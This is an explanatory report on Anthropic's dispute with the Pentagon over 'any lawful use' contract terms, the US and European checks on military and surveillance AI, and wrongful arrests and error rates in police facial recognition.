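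On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, through either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires. The majority had found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

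Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast, since the full court refuses most requests to take a case. Anthropic's case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

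Anthropic won in court in California but has not regained the status of an ordinary supplier. On 22 October Michael wrote that it was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. According to Axios, Anthropic was the only model-maker to reject the "all lawful use" standard. But its competitors' contracts were not identical.

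The parts of its contract that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends largely on the government's own rules. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

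xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly stated that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

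On paper, OpenAI's and Google's terms address the same two dangers as Anthropic's. The terms differ mainly in who decides doubtful cases. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers normally decide whether a use is lawful, and the company may never hear about it. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful.

### Should the elected government decide?

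A government is responsible for defending the whole country and, unlike Amodei, answers to voters. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

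If a ship's crew had seconds to respond to incoming missiles and its defensive software included Claude, it would not have time to call Anthropic to ask whether the next step counts as autonomous warfare. A navy that bought software from five companies might also have to remember five different sets of limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit majority thought weighing such risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

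This is a very good argument against requiring the military to ask permission during an operation, as Anthropic's leaders reportedly proposed in December, but a weaker one against a written limit that both sides accept in advance. A Pentagon spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, clear written limits on those uses would have done little to restrict its plans.

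The argument also treats the Pentagon as if it were the whole elected government. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" rule by memo, without a vote in Congress. In many secret programmes, the executive branch decides for itself what the law permits, and a court may never review its interpretation. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves these decisions to the officials the law is supposed to restrain.

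### May a supplier refuse?

Companies generally choose their customers and the terms on which they sell. They also know things about their products that buyers don't. A helicopter maker can forbid flights above the altitude it has tested without trying to control military policy. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly based on this kind of knowledge. There is also a moral argument, since people who build a tool share some responsibility for uses they could foresee, and the state does not normally force them to help.

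Google had faced the same choice with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Google respected its employees' consciences by declining to renew, and the government still decided whether the project went ahead.

But this also means one company's refusal does little to protect the public, as OpenAI's deal showed. If all four leading developers refused, they might in effect set defence policy for a country that did not elect them. They could also refuse for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as hostility to a particular president or hope of better business in China.

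None of this justifies punishing a company for saying no. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. A company is much less free to decline a contract if it can lose its other customers by doing so.

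### Declining a contract or restricting a tool in use

People arguing over a supplier's "veto" often confuse refusing to sell with interfering after the sale. The military can look elsewhere if a company declines a contract, but soldiers may have no replacement when they need one if the company restricts a tool already in use.

SpaceX's Starlink satellite service shows the danger. Ukraine's forces depended on it for communications during the war with Russia. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend coverage to the coast of Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused because he feared escalation. Coverage there had not been active, so he did not switch anything off. Ukraine had no comparable service, so one businessman's judgment helped decide whether the attack could go ahead.

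Anthropic's case is much closer to declining a contract. Its restrictions were part of the original terms, and the Pentagon asked to change them. The company could not switch off a model on a classified network, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. Even so, the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, and Trump gave it six months to switch.

Trained restrictions are harder to classify. The Pentagon can read a contract before signing it, but it may discover only during an operation that a model refuses certain requests. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, worried at the May hearing about red lines built into the software "that the government isn't aware of". A buyer has good reason to insist that a supplier disclose every restriction it knows of and help test for others. It can also require the supplier to add no new restrictions during the contract and to give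 several months' notice before ending support. Anthropic could have accepted all these conditions and still kept its two limits.

If the Pentagon does not like a supplier's limits, it can buy elsewhere or let the contract end. The government can usually cancel contracts early too. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* noted that the Pentagon had used the supply-chain law rather than these ordinary channels.

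### Should Congress set the limits?

If Congress banned a particular use of AI, the ban would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon. Anthropic would no longer lose business to a less strict competitor, and commanders would have one set of rules to learn. Voters could see how their representatives had voted. Anthropic argues that surveillance law was not written for AI, but that is a reason to pass new legislation, because a contract with one company cannot fill a gap in the law when the Pentagon can buy a similar model from another.

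In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year and can use it to add such limits and revise them as models improve.

The practical objection is that Congress is slow and AI changes quickly. A ban on "autonomous weapons" might cover missile defences that have worked automatically for decades, or miss a system in which a soldier approves hundreds of targets without reading about them. Members of Congress also know less than Anthropic about how models fail, and less than the Pentagon about how it fights. Congress could reduce some of these problems by setting general limits, requiring the Pentagon to write detailed rules under them, and making it report exceptions to the committees that oversee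 it.

Legislation would not remove every disagreement. Congress might allow a use that Anthropic still thinks is wrong, and the company should then be able to decline the work. But because Congress had voted on the use, the company would have a weaker claim to be protecting the public by refusing. The Pentagon could buy from a willing competitor without asking the public to trust an unpublished opinion from its own lawyers.

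## What public checks apply to military and intelligence AI?

If an AI company gives up its own limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do, only the government's limits remain. In the United States, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The main rules on surveillance are statutes that Congress wrote when analysing large amounts of data took far more people.

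### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general category, such as all tanks of a given model.

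Suppose the army wants a drone that searches a valley for missile launchers and destroys any it finds without asking anyone. The review would work like this:

1. Officials check whether the drone needs senior approval. It does, because it chooses its own targets and is meant for attack.
2. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the drone will stay within the intended area and time, and that the design takes account of risks to bystanders. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
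3. The army builds the drone and tests it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it.
4. Before soldiers can use it, senior officials must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. They check the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can quickly correct bad behaviour. Lawyers complete a second review.
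5. The army monitors the drone in use and tests later changes. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings become substantially different from what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approvals. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles and drones are also exempt, because their crews may have only seconds to react. Mistakes with these weapons can still be fatal. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

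The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or unarmed systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

The officials who approve the drone all work for the Pentagon, the department that wants it. One of them is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic over removing its restrictions. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision made a vague review process usable without adding major new limits. The review makes named senior officials take responsibility for a weapon, but nobody outside the Pentagon has a say in the decision.

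### What does human judgment require?

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), someone must assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. That person must also determine that its use will follow the law of war and the military's rules. The phrase "human in the loop", which usually means a person approves each attack, never appeared in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

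"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, but it makes violations hard for an inspector to prove.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a person selected, and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

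US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Just Security article found no reports that the United States was using fully autonomous weapons in attacks, but also no direct Pentagon denial.

### Has the directive been revised?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive by 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) warned that a country hosting US troops might withdraw its permission after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*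 (2026).

The Pentagon has made no widely reported announcement of a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide to the process. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone programmes by October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's planners as writing that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

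### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires countries to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon has required similar reviews since 1974.

Lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They can usually answer these questions once for a new artillery shell. With the army's drone, the answer depends on how often its software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, which may be rare in a desert and common in a town. A software update could also make earlier tests out of date. Article 36 does not require a government to publish its reviews or show them to outsiders, and most of the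 treaty's parties are not known to have a regular procedure for conducting them.

Software that recommends targets may avoid this kind of review because officials can treat it as an office tool. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

### Two presidential memoranda

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. An accompanying framework banned certain uses by national security agencies, such as tracking people solely for exercising their right to free speech. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep an annual inventory. Senior AI officials could waive some of these requirements, and the agencies largely oversaw their own compliance.

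Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" and adopt the best commercial models quickly. They must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

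The new memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It also forbids agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but nobody can sue an agency for breaking the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC dismissed such assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism is fair on surveillance, since a ban on unlawful surveillance prohibits nothing that was legal before. The White House also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so there may be limits the public can't read.

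### What has Congress required?

On military AI, Congress uses its annual defence authorisation acts mostly to require reports from the Pentagon. The act for 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review.

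In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much stronger rules for the 2027 act. The rules would write the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a new directive. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, manual control if the system fails, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central database. The rules would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

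The House version required less than the Senate's. It told the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues, the Arms Control Association reported. One House proposal went further than the directive by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends targets or "materially" influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated bill on 8 December. The Senate's rules will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them in the final act.

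### Why "lawful" surveillance can cover so many people

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets, of whom there were about 292,000 in 2024. When an American emails one of them, the government collects that message too. The FBI can search the collection for the American's name, usually without a warrant. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

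Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years. Even if the law lapses, collection can continue until the court's latest annual approval expires. In a terrorism ruling published in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had needed a warrant for searches of this kind. Her decision does not bind other courts.

Agencies can also buy data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Intelligence agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply to similar data that anyone can buy. The National Security Agency acknowledged in January 2024 that it had bought records of Americans' internet use. That April the House passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

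US privacy law regulates how an agency gets information much more strictly than how the agency uses it. Until recently, the cost of labour provided some protection. If an agency bought a year of location records for a million phones, and an analyst took an hour to work out where each owner lived, worked and worshipped, the job would occupy 500 analysts for a year. A model could do it in days. Each purchase might be lawful, and no judge would have considered whether the government should have profiles of a million people.

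This is why a contract that allows "any lawful use" can permit what most people would call mass surveillance. Internal rules require the agencies to have a valid intelligence purpose and limit how long they may keep information about Americans. But an official can often meet these rules without showing that any particular person did something wrong.

### The European exclusions

The EU AI Act exempts military and national security systems, even when a private contractor runs them. If a police force later uses the same system to find burglars, the act applies to that use. A general-purpose model sold to both armies and businesses also must meet the act's requirements for its civilian uses.

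The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Countries may also exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Governments could have written separate, stricter rules for military AI, but the two exclusions let them keep it outside the new rules.

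Older human rights law still applies to European intelligence services. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. The court can rule the same way on a service that uses AI, but usually only years after the surveillance began.

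### How well do the checks work?

A government's internal checks need staff to carry them out. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials also told the GAO that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (NPR, 2026).

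The office that judges realistic weapons tests, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is shrinking too. Congress created it in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the armed services to assess their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut in its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. A year later, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports. The Senate's rules would give the office more autonomous weapons to evaluate, but that would achieve little without more evaluators.

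Civilian agencies have similar trouble. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials described difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency that can't find these experts depends on the vendor to explain what the product can do.

Recent wars suggest that AI systems that recommend targets need as much attention as autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database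 that analysts used to cross-check intelligence.

Under Directive 3000.09, a system like Lavender would probably not need senior approval. It recommends people to target, and an officer chooses whom to attack, so the weapon that kills them is at most semi-autonomous. The US military has used comparable tools. An American official said that in February 2024 its Maven software helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon has since deployed AI systems in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The public has no reliable count of how often these tools were wrong or officers rejected their recommendations.

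Section 702 is a more encouraging example. The special court criticised the FBI for improper searches, including some about protesters and political donors, and the bureau tightened its rules. Its reported searches about Americans fell from roughly 119,000 in 2022 to 5,500 in 2024. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had failed to count some searches made with a filtering tool, so the true fall was probably smaller. Still, outsiders could detect the problem because the FBI had to keep records of its searches and let them inspect those records. The Senate's proposed records of targeting decisions could similarly help outsiders detect problems with the use of weapons.

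### Would outside review be too slow or reveal secrets?

Military officials have good reason to worry that reviews will cause delays. In Ukraine, drone makers change their software within weeks when Russia finds a new way to jam it. A review that took six months would leave soldiers with drones that no longer worked. But reviewers can approve a range of changes in advance and examine only changes outside that range, and commanders can use a waiver in an emergency.

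In Britain, a minister and a senior judge must normally both approve an interception warrant. In an urgent case the minister can act alone, and the judge must review the decision within three working days. Dutch intelligence services complained that prior approval was too slow for operations against foreign hackers. Since 2024 the Netherlands has replaced some of those approvals with supervision during the operation by a body that can order it to stop. Both methods could work for a new targeting tool or a search through purchased data, but neither would suit a decision to fire a missile.

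Outside reviewers can examine secret work without publishing what they see. Staff of the US Government Accountability Office with security clearances examine secret weapons programmes, and British inspectors can enter intelligence agencies and read their files. In 2019 it became public that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had for years broken the rules on storing people's data. The disclosure led to reforms without revealing whom MI5 was watching.

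Closed committees keep secrets well but can struggle to restrain the programmes they oversee. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret programme to intercept Americans' communications without warrants. He could not consult his staff or outside experts, so he recorded his concerns in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney and kept a copy. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper two years later. A committee that oversees military AI needs its own engineers with security clearances, and enough of its members need to know about a programme to be able to cut its funding.

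Inspectors also need protection from the officials they oversee. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Also in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving the board without a quorum.

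Even when the details must stay secret, the government could publish the numbers of autonomous weapons it has approved, reviews it has waived and serious failures it has recorded. An enemy would learn very little from these numbers, but voters could see whether waivers meant for emergencies had become routine.

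## What happens when police rely on privately owned AI?

Police mistakes with AI are easier to study than military ones because an arrest usually produces court records and sometimes a lawsuit. Researchers can often use those records and a few controlled trials to tell whether a failure came from a private owner's choices, inaccurate software, or officers who trusted a result they should have checked.

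### What do police buy?

The specialised vendors that supply most police AI usually control how a product works, and the police decide how to act on its results.

| Product | Typical suppliers | What the company controls | What the police control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | NEC, Idemia, Clearview AI | The matching method and, at Clearview, the photo database | Watchlists, thresholds, checks before an arrest |
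| Number-plate cameras | Flock Safety, Motorola Solutions | Often the cameras, storage and search network | Who may search, and which forces share data |
| Data platforms | Palantir | The software that links records | Which records go in, and who may see them |
| Crime prediction | PredPol, later called Geolitica | The forecasting software | Where patrols go |
| Report writing | Axon | The instructions to the model, and which drafts it keeps | Which reports to draft, and the final text |

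Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media, so its customers can search for people no police force has ever photographed.

Flock usually owns the cameras it installs. In August 2025 the city of Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract, and the company took most of the cameras down. In September it put them back up without permission. The city sent a legal demand for their removal and covered them in the meantime, whereas it could have switched off cameras of its own.

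Data can also be hard to move. In 2017 the New York Police Department decided to replace Palantir's software with its own. BuzzFeed News reported that the department and Palantir then argued over the analysis that officers had produced with the software, which the department wanted in a format its new system could read. The department owned the records but needed Palantir's help to keep the connections its officers had found between them. It could have protected itself by including a right to export everything in the original contract.

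Flock's main attraction is its network, which lets a detective search cameras used by thousands of other forces. This helps police follow a stolen car across state lines, but it also weakens local privacy rules. In May 2025 an officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

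### Can a defendant examine a vendor's method?

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a secret risk score at sentencing. The score came from COMPAS, a program by Northpointe that compares a person with groups of similar people. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. The judge who sentenced him to six years cited his high score, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

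Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS denied him due process. In *State v. Loomis*, the court disagreed because he could still dispute his score, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explains. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that the court required judges to be warned that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin. This left Loomis in a weak position, because a defendant can correct a mistake about his criminal record but cannot tell whether the program gave that record too much weight. Private ownership was an obstacle, though Wisconsin could have made disclosure a condition of buying the program.

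The secrecy in Francisco Arteaga's case had a different cause. In November 2019 a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. A state investigator ran a facial recognition search, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, which named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of photo line-ups, although one of them had not been there during the robbery.

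Francisco Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the facial recognition search that led police to him, including the software's source code and error rates, any edits to the image, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2023), an appeals court ordered them to supply the rest. The judges reasoned that if the search had produced the wrong man, the real culprit would not have been in the line-ups shown to witnesses.

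The ruling did little for Arteaga. Prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because police in another state had made the match, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. In court, prosecutors had argued that Arteaga should demand the information from New York himself, and he would have had the same trouble if the police had written the software. The prosecutors had not relied on trade secrecy, although some vendors make police sign non-disclosure agreements.

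In June 2026, New Jersey's highest court narrowed the Arteaga ruling when it decided *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). Police investigating a murder had run a facial recognition search on a suspect's Instagram photograph, and an officer reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. But one search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while in another, five images of him took the first five places. When asked about the searches, the state police had no record of them.

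The court held that prosecutors must identify the software, its operator and its database, and disclose the photographs and results. They do not have to hand over source code unless the defendant shows a particular need for it. This is a reasonable compromise. For most defendants, the list of other candidates is more useful than the code because it might include the person who committed the crime. Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know whether the code would help.

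### How many live alerts are wrong?

Live facial recognition software compares each face that passes a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity is above a set threshold. Suppose 50,000 people walk past and five of them are wanted. The system detects 80% of wanted people and gives a false alert for one in every 6,000 others.

- Correct alerts: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- False alerts: 49,995 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 8.3
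- Share of alerts that are wrong: 8.3 ÷ 12.3 ≈ 68%

The system correctly ignores more than 99.98% of the people who aren't wanted, but they so outnumber the wanted people that about eight of the twelve alerts are wrong. A crowd of this size is realistic, since Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in their first operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). The error rate comes from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which measured it in 2023 in the Metropolitan Police's NEC software, using a watchlist of 10,000 people and a fairly low threshold.

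The Met now does much better than this. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, it reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000, from more than three million faces. At this rate, the crowd in the example would produce four correct alerts and, on average, one sixth of a false one, so only about 4% of alerts would be wrong. The Met's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gave a figure of 12 false alerts in a year, also from more than three million faces.

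Police usually quote errors as a share of everyone scanned, which makes the error rate look tiny. Western Australia Police put the error rate in their 2026 trial at 0.00065%, or nine false alerts among 1,380,882 faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). But there were only 292 alerts, so 3.08% of them were wrong, as Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) points out. The second figure matters more to someone an officer has just stopped. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

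A facial recognition system can produce very few false alerts and still be useless. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the pilot ended in September without an arrest after more than half a million scans.

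The Met's results show a substantial benefit. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported that its deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and that more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. Total arrests have since passed 2,100. In Croydon, south London, a six-month pilot with cameras on lampposts and other street structures led to 173 arrests. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, in UK 173 arresti durante test ma è polemica* (2026) reported that police acknowledged one misidentification among nearly half a million faces.

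The Met also said crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes over the year.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, which is hard to judge without knowing the racial makeup of the people scanned. If 40% of those scanned had been black and the software treated everyone alike, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people only about 1% of the time. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce this result, because the software falsely flags people who resemble someone on the list.

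The evidence of bias is clearer for retrospective searches, in which police compare a recorded image with a database of custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the national system, which uses software from the German company Cognitec. At a low threshold, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Police leaders had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias in Cognitec's software, but lowered it again when forces complained that they were getting too few leads.

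Inspectors reported in November 2026 that some British investigators did not know a retrospective facial recognition match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

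In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a Shinola store. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. Police had then shown six photographs to a security guard, who picked Williams. According to a complaint described by Good Morning America, the guard had not seen the theft and had only watched the same footage. The line-up therefore tested whether Williams looked like the man in the video, a comparison the software had already made.

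At least 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because many defendants never learn that police used the technology. Miami police made 2,500 searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, but fewer than 7% of defendants were told about the technology's use, according to the AI Incident Database. Without a reliable national count of searches, nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

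Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe 14 of the cases. Police arrested at least seven people after witnesses picked them from line-ups built around a false facial recognition match. The software finds people who look like the suspect, so an innocent person it matches will often look more like the suspect than anyone else in the line-up.

Officers also ignored obvious differences between the suspects and the people they arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

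A facial recognition match can pass through several organisations before anyone checks it. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The bank told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but did not say who had run the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her.

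Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, was also in custody for months. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, where police sought a warrant after an investigator in a neighbouring force matched her photograph to a fake identity card. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a match by a casino's own facial recognition system (Burt, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026).

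Public ownership would not have stopped most of these arrests. In the arrest of Robert Dillon, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used a system that another sheriff's office operates with Idemia's algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The software found a lookalike, as any such system sometimes will. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, instead of investigating further.

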